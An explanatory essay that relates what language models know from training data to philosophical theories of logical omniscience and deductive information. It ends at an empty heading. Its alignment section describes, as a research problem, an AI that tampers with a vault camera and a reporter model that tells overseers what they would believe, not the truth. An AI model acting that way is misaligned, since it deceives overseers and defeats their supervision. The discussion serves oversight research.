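# Knowledge implied by training data and knowledge that requires new computation

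## The question, and three kinds of answer

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue text, which lets it answer questions. Some of its answers appeared in that text almost word for word. Others follow from the text but had never been written down, and working them out could take anything from one easy step to centuries of computation. This difference affects what it means to say that a model "knows" something. It matters especially in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because several plans for supervising very capable models depend on getting a model to reveal answers, which can work only if the model already contains them.

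### How a language model comes to hold an answer

Developers build a language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage in which they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model's task at each point is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. When the network predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts the weights a little. The finished model has no copy of the text to consult, so whatever it retains is stored in the weights.

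To produce one token, the model runs through all its layers once, in order. This is called a forward pass, and it has the same number of steps whatever the question. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, uses the same 34 layers for "two plus two" as for a problem in number theory. A model can take more steps by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each additional token requires another forward pass, which can use the text written so far.

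After pretraining, developers train the model further. Fine-tuning uses a chosen dataset, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and developers adjust its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often score the attempts by checking the final answer or running the code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of the recent progress came from training models to write out explicit reasoning steps and letting them work longer on each question.

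### Five questions for one model

Suppose that one such model, with a large part of the public web in its training data, receives these questions:

1. What is the capital of Germany?
2. What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?
3. What is 37 × 43?
4. What are the prime factors of this 600-digit number? (It is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each.)
5. Is every even number greater than two the sum of two primes?

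Berlin is a **stored answer**: the training data stated it, and training encoded it in the weights. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026), a study of honesty in language models, considers only the data. It counts a question as answerable if some training document directly contains the necessary information, and expects the model to reply "I don't know" otherwise. But a document can be in the data without leaving an answer that the model can reliably produce. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and yet give Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reserves "knowledge" for information that a model holds independently of the form in which the data presented it, and treats the retention of an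 exact sentence as memorisation. A stored answer can be either, though a memorised sentence is of little use when the question is worded differently.

Austin is an **inferable answer**: it is not stated in the training data but follows from stored material in a few steps. Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers can rarely be sure that no web page put these two facts together, so evidence from inside the network helps. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic, reaches Austin through an internal representation of Texas. When they replaced that representation with one of California, the model answered Sacramento, which it would not have done if it were simply recalling a sentence about Dallas.

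A model that knows both facts may still fail to combine them. In *MicroLens* (2026), Gemma-3-4B-it answered 30 of 51 similar questions about world cities correctly. In most of its errors on questions of this form, it gave the intermediate answer, such as Switzerland for Zurich. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* leaves out such derivations, along with mathematical reasoning. This simplification is sensible for a test of recall, but it would be too strict as a general standard of honesty, because "I don't know" is a misleading reply from a model that could reach Austin in two steps.

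The product 37 × 43 could be stored or inferable. Some web pages print multiplication tables of that size, so the model may have 1591 stored. Or it may calculate the answer by adding 37 × 40 = 1480 and 37 × 3 = 111. The answer looks the same either way. Whether an answer is stored or inferable depends on the data and the model as well as the question.

The factors of the 600-digit number are an **answer that needs computation**, meaning that stored facts and rules determine it, but finding it requires a long search, proof or simulation. The model has the definition of a prime, the rules of division and descriptions of several factoring algorithms. The question supplies the number, so no fact is missing, and only one pair of primes has that number as its product. The simplest method is to divide by each prime in turn. For 1591 this succeeds at the twelfth prime, 37. For the 600-digit number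 it could take about 10<sup>297</sup> divisions. Much better algorithms exist, but no published one would finish in a usable time on ordinary computers.

There is no natural point between a 4-digit number and a 600-digit one at which factoring stops being a short inference and becomes a search. "A few steps" is vague, and although definitions based on the amount of computation can make it more exact, somebody still has to choose the threshold. Answers also move from one kind to another over time. In 1977 mathematicians published a 129-digit number as a challenge, and its two prime factors weren't found until 1994, by a team using a large network of volunteers' computers. Those factors now appear on many web pages that can be included in a model's training data, so a model can recall an answer that once took a very large computation to find.

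The last question on the list, Goldbach's conjecture, is harder to classify because nobody has published an accepted proof or counterexample. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation (perhaps a hopelessly long one) would show this. If it is true, the usual axioms of mathematics may yield a proof, and then the answer needs computation just as the factors do. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem leaves open the possibility that the conjecture is true and cannot be proved from those axioms, so that no amount of reasoning from them would settle it. An open conjecture therefore belongs only provisionally among the answers that need computation.

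No amount of computation can answer some questions, because no existing data settle them. An example is how many people in a town carry a virus for which nobody has tested them. Answering such questions requires an observation or an experiment, and they fall outside the classification.

### Two senses of "implied"

Training data D can imply an answer A deductively or inductively. The implication is deductive if A must be true whenever D is true, and inductive if P(A | D), the probability of A given D, is high but less than 1.

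The prime factors follow deductively from the number and the rules of arithmetic. Fierro and colleagues give an example that is inductive instead. They ask whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he resides in Miami. Footballers tend to live near their club, but they don't have to. A model that concluded Messi lives in Miami because he plays there would usually be right in such cases, but would sometimes be wrong without making an error in reasoning.

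The two senses differ in the case of Goldbach's conjecture. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to more than 10<sup>18</sup>, which is good inductive evidence but not a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem was in a similar position until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) credits Wiles's deduction with justifying belief in the theorem, explaining why it is true, and connecting it to elliptic curves and modular forms in other parts of mathematics. In the strictly logical sense, a deduction adds nothing to its premises. Yet mathematicians learned a great deal from this one that they could not have learned by looking harder at what they already accepted, because someone had to work out the proof.

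The same paper raises a difficulty for the distinction itself. An inference looks ampliative when its conclusion goes beyond its premises, as in the Messi case. The paper argues that it stops being ampliative once the relevant probabilistic assumptions are added to the premises. Given a stated probability that a player lives near his club, it follows deductively that Messi probably lives in Miami. This seems correct, but it changes the conclusion from an address to a probability, and somebody has to supply the assumptions, which the training data may not contain. The older distinction is still the useful one for judging whether a model's answer had to be right.

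An answer can be implied in either sense whether it takes little effort or a lot to work out. The guess about Messi is inductive and takes almost no computation. A weather forecast for Thursday is also inductive, since today's measurements do not guarantee it, but it requires a large simulation. An answer that needs computation may therefore be certain or only probable. Deductive cases make cleaner experiments because the premises clearly determine the answer in advance.

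### Why the question arose in AI alignment

Developers steer current models largely by human judgement. People rate a model's outputs, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rated behaviour more common. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Its overseers could not reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

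They might, however, get the information from the model by elicitation, which means getting a model to report or use what it already has. This can be done by prompting it, by light fine-tuning, or by reading its activations, the numbers its units produce during a forward pass. A model's latent knowledge is information that it represents or uses internally but does not state when asked.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a problem that the center presented as central to alignment. In their example, an AI system operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond, and it chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Some sequences of actions produce a picture of a safe diamond only because they tamper with the camera. The argument is that a model that predicts this picture correctly must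 have represented the tampering somewhere, so the fact is already in the model and the remaining task is to train the model to report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu do not think this is easy. Training on questions that people can answer might produce a model that reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Such a model would do perfectly in training but fail when the video is misleading.

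Burns and colleagues start from a similar premise but are more hopeful. They reason that a model that can generate complicated code should intuitively also know whether the code does what the user asked, so a weak supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows". When they fine-tuned strong models on the labels of weaker ones, the strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. Awano and Suzuki (2026) keep the premise in a later theoretical paper, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They prove for two-layer networks that a strong model can learn a task efficiently from a specialised weak one, and they describe the training as eliciting knowledge that the strong model acquired in pretraining.

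Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic because of what they called pretraining leakage. The text on which developers pretrain today's models contains many examples of human-level performance. Simple science questions like those in one of the test sets, for instance, very probably appeared there in some form. Exposure to good answers of this kind may make a model's abilities artificially easy to elicit. Future models may have superhuman abilities of which the data contain no examples, because the models acquired them through reinforcement learning or self-supervised learning (learning from raw data without labels) rather than by imitating people. Such latent abilities would perhaps be harder to elicit than the human-level ones observed in the data. The researchers conjectured that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning.

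They also offered initial evidence that the problem is not fatal. They took image models pretrained with DINO, a method that uses no classification labels, and trained them on labels produced by AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier from 2012. The stronger models became much more accurate than AlexNet. So elicitation can reach at least some abilities that the data never displayed. But pretraining had already given these models good representations of images, so they only had to learn which names to attach to them.

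Latent knowledge is still something the model has, so the contrast between observed and latent knowledge leaves out knowledge that doesn't exist until an algorithm runs. The model can't report such knowledge beforehand. Christiano and colleagues came close to this possibility when they imagined a model with a "cognitive scratchspace", such as pen and paper or an external calculator, and noted that algorithms running there could build up latent knowledge of their own.

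The million lines of code show how this could matter. The model may well have worked out whether the code follows the user's instructions while writing it. But whether the code is safe to run can depend on what it does with one rare input. The code and the rules of the programming language fully determine that behavior, but it may be that nobody, including the model, has traced it. What can an overseer learn from a model that does not contain the answer until someone computes it? An honest model would have to reply that it does not know, and from outside that reply looks the same as one from a model that cannot recall the answer or is concealing it.

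## Why having the premises is not having the conclusion

A model can have a program and the rules of its programming language without knowing whether the program is safe to run. Philosophers ran into a similar problem decades earlier, when they tried to describe human knowledge. Their standard formal theories imply that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. They call this idealisation logical omniscience, and no real person fits it. A student, for example, can learn the axioms of arithmetic in an afternoon and never find out most of what they entail.

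But people rarely miss the simplest consequences of their beliefs. Anybody who believes that it is sunny and windy also believes that it is sunny. A realistic theory has to allow that people can be ignorant of a difficult theorem while ruling out that they miss something this simple, and the main attempts have all had trouble with one requirement or the other.

### Knowledge as truth in every remaining world

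In 1962 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed analysing knowledge with possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way that things could be. What a person knows rules out some worlds, and she knows a sentence if it is true in all the worlds that remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives this as the typical reading of "agent a knows that φ" in formal work.

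Suppose possible worlds differ only in whether it is sunny and whether it is windy, so there are four. A woman who sees sunlight through her window can exclude the two where it isn't sunny. It is sunny in both remaining worlds, so she knows it is sunny. It is windy in only one of them, so she doesn't know whether it is windy.

Let K be the set of worlds compatible with what she knows, and let [A] be the set of worlds in which a sentence A is true. She knows A if K lies inside [A]. A entails B if [A] lies inside [B], because B is true wherever A is. If she knows A, and A entails B, then K lies inside [A], which lies inside [B], so she knows B. Her knowledge is therefore closed under entailment. The argument also works for several premises, since K then lies inside the set of worlds where all of them are true.

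In this model, it makes no difference whether the reasoning from A to B takes one line or a thousand pages. A logical truth needs no premises, because it is true in every world. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out that all agents therefore know every tautology, whatever its length and however little memory or time they have. Anyone who believes a sentence also believes every other sentence that is true in exactly the same worlds, a consequence that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats separately. The truths of arithmetic are true in all worlds, so on this theory someone who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 already believes Fermat's Last Theorem.

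Hintikka (1989; first published 1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, called the assumption of logical omniscience obviously mistaken and admitted that it seemed to be a grave objection to his whole approach. The approach survived partly because it is mathematically convenient, but there is also a deeper reason for it, which Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, trace to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In his view, roughly, a person believes P if she is in a state that, under good conditions, she would be in only if P were so. Tree rings carry information about age in a similar way. If a tree has 37 rings, they carry the information that it is 37 years old and also that its age is a prime number, with no further change in the wood. If belief works like this, we should expect it to be closed under logical consequence.

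### Why obvious steps are enough

The same problem arises for credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Bayesian decision theory recommends actions based on a person's credences and the value she places on the possible outcomes. It assumes that her credences obey the axioms of probability, which give every logical truth a credence of 1. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a short proof that the problem remains even if we require her to get only the easy entailments right.

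Let q be a function that assigns a credence to each sentence. It respects the entailment from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B). This is a modest demand. Since "it is sunny and windy" entails "it is sunny", nobody should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Now take a chain of sentences A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub>, each of which obviously entails the next. If q respects every step, then

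q(A<sub>1</sub>) ≤ q(A<sub>2</sub>) ≤ … ≤ q(A<sub>n</sub>),

and therefore q(A<sub>1</sub>) ≤ q(A<sub>n</sub>). So q also respects the entailment from A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub>, however hard that is to see. In particular, a person who is certain of A<sub>1</sub> must be certain of A<sub>n</sub>. Many proofs lead by obvious steps to a conclusion that is not obvious at all, and anyone who respected all the steps would have to accept the conclusion before reading the proof.

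The requirement could be loosened slightly to let credence fall by up to 0.01 at each step. A hundred steps could then take it from certainty to zero, so the proof would no longer force anyone to accept the conclusion of a long argument. But the looser requirement would also allow a credence of 0.60 in "it is sunny and windy" and 0.59 in "it is sunny", which is the kind of mistake the original was meant to exclude.

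The proof assumes that the person has a single credence function at a given time. Elga and Rayo give up this assumption and let her have several. They also mention the alternative of keeping one function and restricting how it may change as she thinks.

### Ignorance about words, and divided belief

The idea that a person has several bodies of belief comes from Stalnaker and from David Lewis. Stalnaker combined it with the idea that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about words. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, a blog post from 2026, illustrates this with a man in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is quite sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" picks out. On Stalnaker's view, all correct sentences of arithmetic express the same necessary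 truth, which everybody trivially believes. But a person may not know that a particular string of symbols expresses it. That is a contingent fact, because people could have used the symbols differently.

Stalnaker saw that this was not enough. Suppose a student knows two facts about the sentences of a logical system, that each axiom expresses a truth and that the rule of inference leads only from truths to truths. Together these facts entail, for each theorem, that it expresses a truth, so by closure the student knows this too. The student is still omniscient, but about sentences rather than numbers. Bjerring and Tang also cite the philosopher Mark Jago's example of a chess player who fails to spot a winning strategy, which doesn't seem to be a gap in the player's knowledge of language.

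This is why Stalnaker also appealed to fragmentation. A fragmented person has several bodies of belief, and different ones guide her in different situations. Lewis wrote that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he didn't notice because he never used them all at once. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran northeast to southwest.

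Each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so closure applies within a fragment but not across fragments. A student who has the axioms in one fragment and the rule of inference in another may not know the theorems.

### The crossword solver's access table

Elga and Rayo turn fragmentation into a decision theory. They imagine two people working on a crossword clue that asks for a six-letter English word ending in MT. One fills in "dreamt". The other leaves the answer blank, although he can spell the word and would use it correctly in an essay. He would also say yes if someone asked him whether "dreamt" is a word ending in MT.

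Does the puzzled solver have the information? A simple yes predicts that he will fill in the blanks, and a simple no predicts that he will misspell the word in his essay. Elga and Rayo conclude that one has to say under which access condition he has it, meaning for which task or in response to which question. They describe his state of mind with an access table, which pairs each condition with its own probability function:

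| Access condition | Probability function | Probability that "dreamt" is an English word with this spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the clue, with "dreamt" in mind | P<sub>1</sub> | High |
| Working on the clue, without "dreamt" in mind | P<sub>2</sub> | Low |

A rational person in a given condition chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to that condition's probability function. When a person's table has only one row, this is ordinary decision theory. Elga and Rayo ascribe beliefs on the basis of the whole table and the behaviour it predicts, so the low probability in the table does not mean that the solver believes "dreamt" is not a word.

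People can often recall a fact when asked one question but not when asked another. In Elga and Rayo (2019), *Fragmentation and information access*, Jack has a neighbour named Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. The two questions are examples of what the paper calls "elicitation conditions". Jack resembles the model in the previous section that could complete a sentence about Germany's capital but failed when the same fact came in another form.

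Access tables also deal with the chaining proof. Elga and Rayo call a sentence salient if the person is attending to it, and they require her to respect obvious entailments only among salient sentences. Suppose she is attending to "it is sunny" and to "it is windy and rainy", but not to "it is rainy" by itself. She must then see that "it is sunny, and it is windy and rainy" entails "it is windy and rainy". She need not see under this condition that "it is windy and rainy" entails "it is rainy", but she must see it under some other condition, in which she is attending to "it is rainy". Every obvious step appears somewhere in her table, but no single function has to respect them all, so the inequalities can't form a chain.

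Their historical example is the logician Gottlob Frege, who built a system of mathematics on axioms that included his Basic Law V. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the system was inconsistent. Frege understood his axioms thoroughly. On this account, he respected each obvious inference under some condition, but before Russell's letter he had not been in a condition where the instance of Basic Law V that leads to the contradiction was salient.

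### Omniscience inside a fragment

Bjerring and Tang, in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, object that fragmentation leaves too much omniscience. They grant Stalnaker both of his ideas and suppose that one of a person's fragments contains a few premises and the general rules needed to derive some conclusion from them. The premises and rules hold in every world compatible with that fragment. The first line of the derivation is therefore true in all of those worlds too, so the person knows it in that fragment. The same reasoning applies to each later line, including the conclusion. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to derive extremely complicated sentences, and the person would have to know them all.

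A defender of fragmentation could divide the mind more finely, so that no fragment contains both the premises and the rule. But then it is hard to explain why people succeed at easy inferences. On this view, a person might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and still not conclude that it has many fountains. The proposal is also implausible for people working on a problem. In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Soysal also argues against fragmentation, and observes that chess players still know the rules and the position on the board while they play.

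Another defence is that someone may know a rule in general without recognising a particular case of it. This happens to students of logic. Bjerring and Tang reply that it is usually because the student doesn't understand the form of a complicated sentence, whereas their argument assumes a reasoner who understands every sentence she starts from.

Elga and Rayo's own defence is that the conclusion may not be salient. Bjerring and Tang test this with two sentences, S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub>. These entail "S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub>", which together with S<sub>2</sub> entails "S<sub>2</sub>, and S<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub>". Why would this slightly longer sentence escape a person who is attending to all its parts and to the rule that combines them? The question is fair for one extra step, but the same rule also yields sentences a million words long, which nobody has in mind. So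 at some point the results must stop being salient, and the theory of access tables doesn't explain where. The objection shows that no row of the table can contain a fully general rule of inference, although first-year logic students seem to have such rules in mind without seeing all their consequences. It doesn't refute the formal model, in which only salient sentences impose any requirement.

Lewis's example of the streets raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one of his fragments contained the beliefs that Nassau Street ran east to west and that the railroad was parallel to it. By closure, that fragment also contained the belief that the railroad did not run north to south, so there should be situations in which he acted on this belief. But *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* points out that there may have been none. If Lewis had been standing on the tracks and wanted to see the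 rest of the railroad, he might have walked north or south.

### Impossible worlds

A more radical reply allows impossible worlds, where something impossible happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives the Law of Non-Contradiction and the Law of Excluded Middle as examples of logical laws that may fail in such worlds. Suppose that K, the set of worlds compatible with what a student knows, may include a world where the axioms of arithmetic are true and Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Then she can know the axioms without knowing the theorem, so closure fails, as it should.

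It is difficult to decide which impossible worlds to admit. If all of them are admitted, there is a world where it is sunny and windy but not sunny, and the theory can no longer explain why people get simple inferences right. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, notes that it is easy to describe agents in this way who can't perform even the most elementary deductions. Describing competent agents is much harder. If every obvious step must hold in every admitted world, then A<sub>2</sub> is true in any world where A<sub>1</sub> is true, and so on to A<sub>n</sub>. So if a theorem has a proof in obvious steps, there is no admitted world where the axioms are true and the theorem is not. This is the same argument as the chaining proof, with truth at a world in place of credence.

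Schwarz instead objects that the impossible situation is hard to describe convincingly. He imagines making a chess move that he thinks is safe but that allows his opponent to checkmate him in two moves. On the view he is questioning, he gave some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe. This might be a situation in which the opponent's bishop can't move to the square from which it attacks, except that he knew it could. He finds other descriptions, such as one in which the attack is no threat, no more convincing.

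### Three facts but not eight

Schwarz concludes that in the chess game he had the information he needed but couldn't access it. A friend could have explained the problem using only steps he already knew: the bishop goes here, you have two replies, and each reply allows mate. He gives another example from a conversation with his ten-year-old daughter about why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b). Since 3 divides 9a, only a + b matters. She already knew every fact in this explanation but could still learn from it.

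Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds, but still too crude. People can usually combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but they fail with seven or eight. If the facts are in separate fragments, it is unclear why a person can combine three. If they are all in one fragment, closure implies that she can combine any number. Schwarz suggests that the failure is one of retrieval, since a person may have the information in a format that is hard to convert or in a poorly indexed part of memory. He doubts that there is a simple general theory of such failures.

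*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes a mechanism that does depend on the number of steps. A machine receives two logical formulas and tries to transform one into the other by a fixed rule. If it succeeds within a set time, it reports that the first entails the second. Otherwise it halts. The machine may confirm that s<sub>1</sub> entails s<sub>2</sub> and that s<sub>2</sub> entails s<sub>3</sub>, but run out of time on s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>3</sub>, even though nothing in it is fragmented. It can confirm each obvious step but not the whole inference because each step uses some of the available time. This seems to explain Schwarz's observation better than any division of belief does.

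Stalnaker later conceded part of this point. In 2021 he described a machine with two components, each of which works out whether one of two input numbers is odd or even. The machine has the information that settles whether the sum is odd or even, but it can't act on this information until someone adds a third component to compare the results. He noted that each component also has the information that settles whether its own number is prime. That information is in one place, but the machine still can't use it without further computation.

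Computer scientists had already developed formal models of agents who don't know everything that follows from what they know. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007), Halpern and Pucella compare four approaches, including impossible worlds and "algorithmic knowledge", in which what an agent knows depends on what its algorithm can compute. They find that the approaches can describe the same states of knowledge in some settings but not in others, especially those involving probabilities. Soysal's proposal is similar in that it replaces fragmentation with a computational model of knowledge, though it keeps Stalnaker's idea about words.

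### Two questions about 1591

Stalnaker's factoring example shows what computation adds. Anyone who can multiply will quickly confirm that 43 × 37 equals 1591. Finding the prime factors of 1591 takes most people much longer, because a person who tries each prime in turn fails eleven times before reaching 37.

It is true in every possible world that 43 × 37 = 1591 and that the prime factors of 1591 are 37 and 43. In the theory of possible worlds, these two statements therefore have the same content, so a difference in information about numbers can't explain why finding the factors is harder than confirming the product. An access table can at least record this difference, with a separate row for each task.

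There is also a shortcut for factoring 1591. It equals 1600 − 9, or 40² − 3², and a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), so the factors are 40 − 3 and 40 + 3, or 37 and 43. A person who is stuck may see this at once if someone suggests looking for two squares. The suggestion doesn't mention 37 or 43, but it prompts her to rewrite the number in a form that lets her read off the answer. This is the sort of conversion Schwarz has in mind, and "access" seems a good word for what the person gains.

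The 600-digit number in the last section is different. If someone supplies its two 300-digit prime factors, a person can check them by hand with the school method, though the roughly 90,000 single-digit multiplications would be tedious. Finding the primes is far beyond any person, and the hint about squares no longer helps. The number is a difference of two suitable squares, but finding those squares is just as hard, because anyone who had them could calculate the factors immediately. The whole argument is short enough to write out, but nobody can tell which argument it is without already having the primes.

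A person who has the number seems to lack more than access to its factors. The solver who can't think of "dreamt" has the word in memory and uses it on other occasions without anyone supplying it. There is no such occasion for the factors. A person can confirm them when a question includes them, but then the question has supplied them.

Elga and Rayo's definition also suggests that the answer is no. In *Fragmentation and information access*, "accessible" means immediately available, even if the person had not represented the information in advance. Similarly, some buyers don't care whether a bookseller takes a book from a warehouse or prints it on demand, as long as it ships quickly. The definition therefore covers the product 43 × 37, which many people work out rather than remember, but not something that takes years to produce. The paper also describes an intermediate case, in which a person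 with an ordinary phone book wants to know whose number is 545-3899. Finding out means reading through hundreds of pages, but the entry is there, whereas the factors are not stored in anyone's memory.

In Elga and Rayo's account of thinking, each step draws attention to new sentences, and the logical information this makes available becomes part of every row of the table, until the conclusion follows. But if having each step in some row already counted as having the conclusion, distributed over the whole table, then everyone would already have every theorem with a proof in obvious steps. Logical omniscience would then return for the table as a whole.

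*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* allows a broader use of the word. Under its definition, a system has access to information for a given behaviour and condition if, in that condition, it is disposed to make the behaviour depend on the information. Conditions include time and computing power, so a machine that would print the factors after ten years of work has access to them when given ten years. The definition is consistent, but it counts both a different question and ten years of computation as changes in condition. A better question can bring out "dreamt", or even the factors of 1591, but a question that brings out the factors of the 600-digit number has to contain information that nobody has until someone does the work. Access tables don't measure that work, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has argued should be part of any account of knowledge.

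## Measuring how far a conclusion lies from its premises

There are at least three ways to measure how easily a conclusion follows from its premises. They come from logic, the theory of computation and machine learning, and they do not always rank inferences in the same order.

### The scandal of deduction

In the early 1950s Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed a theory of semantic information, in which a sentence is informative to the extent that it rules out possibilities. Let Pr(A) be the probability of a sentence A before anyone has gathered evidence. The information in A is then

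INF(A) = −log<sub>2</sub> Pr(A) bits.

Suppose the four worlds of sun and wind in the last section are equally likely. "It is sunny and windy" is true in one of the four, so it carries 2 bits. "It is sunny" is true in two, so it carries 1 bit. The longer sentence excludes every world that the shorter one does, so someone who already accepts the longer sentence learns nothing from the shorter one.

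The same holds for every valid inference. If A entails B, B rules out no world that A leaves open, however long the proof. A logical truth rules out no worlds, so it carries 0 bits. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* treats this problem and logical omniscience as two forms of the same problem, because if a conclusion adds nothing to the premises, anyone who has the premises already has the conclusion.

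The philosopher Carl Hempel accepted the result in 1945, writing that Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing objectively new compared with the postulates of geometry, although it may be psychologically new to people who hadn't noticed that the postulates contained it. D'Agostino and Floridi (2008), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, quote Hintikka's response that there is "an equally disquieting scandal of deduction" alongside the unsolved problems about induction, which C. D. Broad had called a scandal of philosophy. The difficulty is that if deduction gives us no new information, it is hard to see why anybody does mathematics.

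Hintikka, in *Surface Information and Depth Information* (1970), answered by distinguishing two amounts of information. Depth information is the classical amount, which deduction never increases. Surface information depends on how far someone has looked. A description of the world counts as possible until someone finds it inconsistent, and some inconsistencies show up only when the reasoner considers more individuals together. Hintikka measured this by the depth of a sentence, the length of its longest chain of nested and connected quantifiers ("every" and "some"). "Everyone has a parent" has depth 2, while deriving "Everyone has a grandparent" from it takes a third individual, the parent's parent, and so gives a sentence of depth 3. Steps like this can add surface information by revealing that a description that looked possible is contradictory.

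Hintikka also had a practical reason for the distinction. A systematic search will eventually find any such contradiction that exists, but no general procedure can determine in every case whether one exists. So nobody can always calculate how much depth information a sentence carries. He considered measures of information that people cannot calculate "well-nigh absurd".

Hintikka's own measure covers too little. As D'Agostino and Floridi point out, it gives a positive value only to some inferences about relations between individuals. It gives zero to all inferences about properties alone and to all of propositional logic, which deals with "not", "and", "or" and "if". Hintikka was content with this because a mechanical procedure settles every question in propositional logic. One writes out a truth table with a row for each combination of truth values, and checks that the conclusion is true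 in every row where the premises are. But a table for n basic sentences has 2<sup>n</sup> rows. Three sentences need 8 rows, and three hundred need about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast on every problem, and most experts believe there is none. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore apply Hintikka's argument to his own measure, objecting that a measure people can calculate in principle but never in practice is hardly less absurd than one they can't calculate at all.

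### Counting nested assumptions

Their alternative ranks propositional inferences by how much a reasoner has to suppose along the way. Consider three premises:

- The train is late or the bus is late.
- If the train is late, Ana misses the meeting.
- If the bus is late, Ana misses the meeting.

It follows that Ana misses the meeting. D'Agostino and Floridi's basic rules work only on sentences that the reasoner already holds to be true or false. One rule derives B from "A or B" and "not A", and another derives B from "if A then B" and A. Neither applies here, because the reasoner doesn't know whether the train is late or whether the bus is, so the conclusion does not follow at depth 0.

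If someone adds that the train is on time, the basic rules are enough to infer that the bus is late and therefore that Ana misses the meeting, so this inference has depth 0.

Without that extra premise, the reasoner has to make a temporary assumption. The reasoner first assumes that the train is late, in which case Ana misses the meeting. The reasoner then assumes that the train isn't late, in which case the bus is late and Ana still misses the meeting. Since the result is the same either way, the reasoner can drop the assumption and keep the conclusion. D'Agostino and Floridi call the assumption "virtual information" because the premises do not contain it. Only one assumption is in force at a time, so the inference has depth 1. If either case had required a further assumption within it, the depth would have been 2.

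Sudoku illustrates the difference. Some cells are easy because the digits already in place leave only one option, and D'Agostino and Floridi compare these to depth 0. In harder puzzles, a player may have to pencil in a digit, see what follows, and perhaps pencil in another while still testing the first.

Deciding what follows takes more time as depth increases. For a problem of size n, a procedure can do it in time that grows no faster than n² at depth 0 and n<sup>2k+2</sup> at depth k. D'Agostino and Floridi state the general bound here but leave the full proof to a later paper. If n is 100, the bound is 10<sup>4</sup> steps at depth 0, 10<sup>8</sup> at depth 1 and 10<sup>12</sup> at depth 2, ignoring constant factors. Only unlimited depth covers all of classical logic, and the bound then becomes exponential.

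The chaining argument from the last section still works at each depth. If a conclusion follows at depth k, a reasoner can add it to her premises, and anything that then follows at depth k already followed from the original premises at depth k. So a reasoner who accepts every depth-0 step must accept the result of any number of them. This is still far from omniscience, because even the conclusion about Ana lies outside depth 0.

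But depth is a poor guide to length. It measures how much a line of reasoning branches, so reasoning that never branches has depth 0 however long it is. D'Agostino and Floridi give an example that takes eleven steps from seven premises and has depth 0, and a chain of ten thousand "if" sentences would also have depth 0. Most people would find the conclusion about Ana much easier than either of these.

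This measure does capture the asymmetry between multiplying two numbers and recovering them from their product very well. Propositional sentences can describe each of the simple gates in an electronic circuit that multiplies two numbers. If the premises also give the digits of the two factors, the reasoner can derive the output of each gate in turn, up to the product, at depth 0. If they give only the product, the basic rules may soon yield no new conclusions. The reasoner then has to assume a value for one unknown digit, then a value for another within that assumption, and so on.

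### Finding and checking

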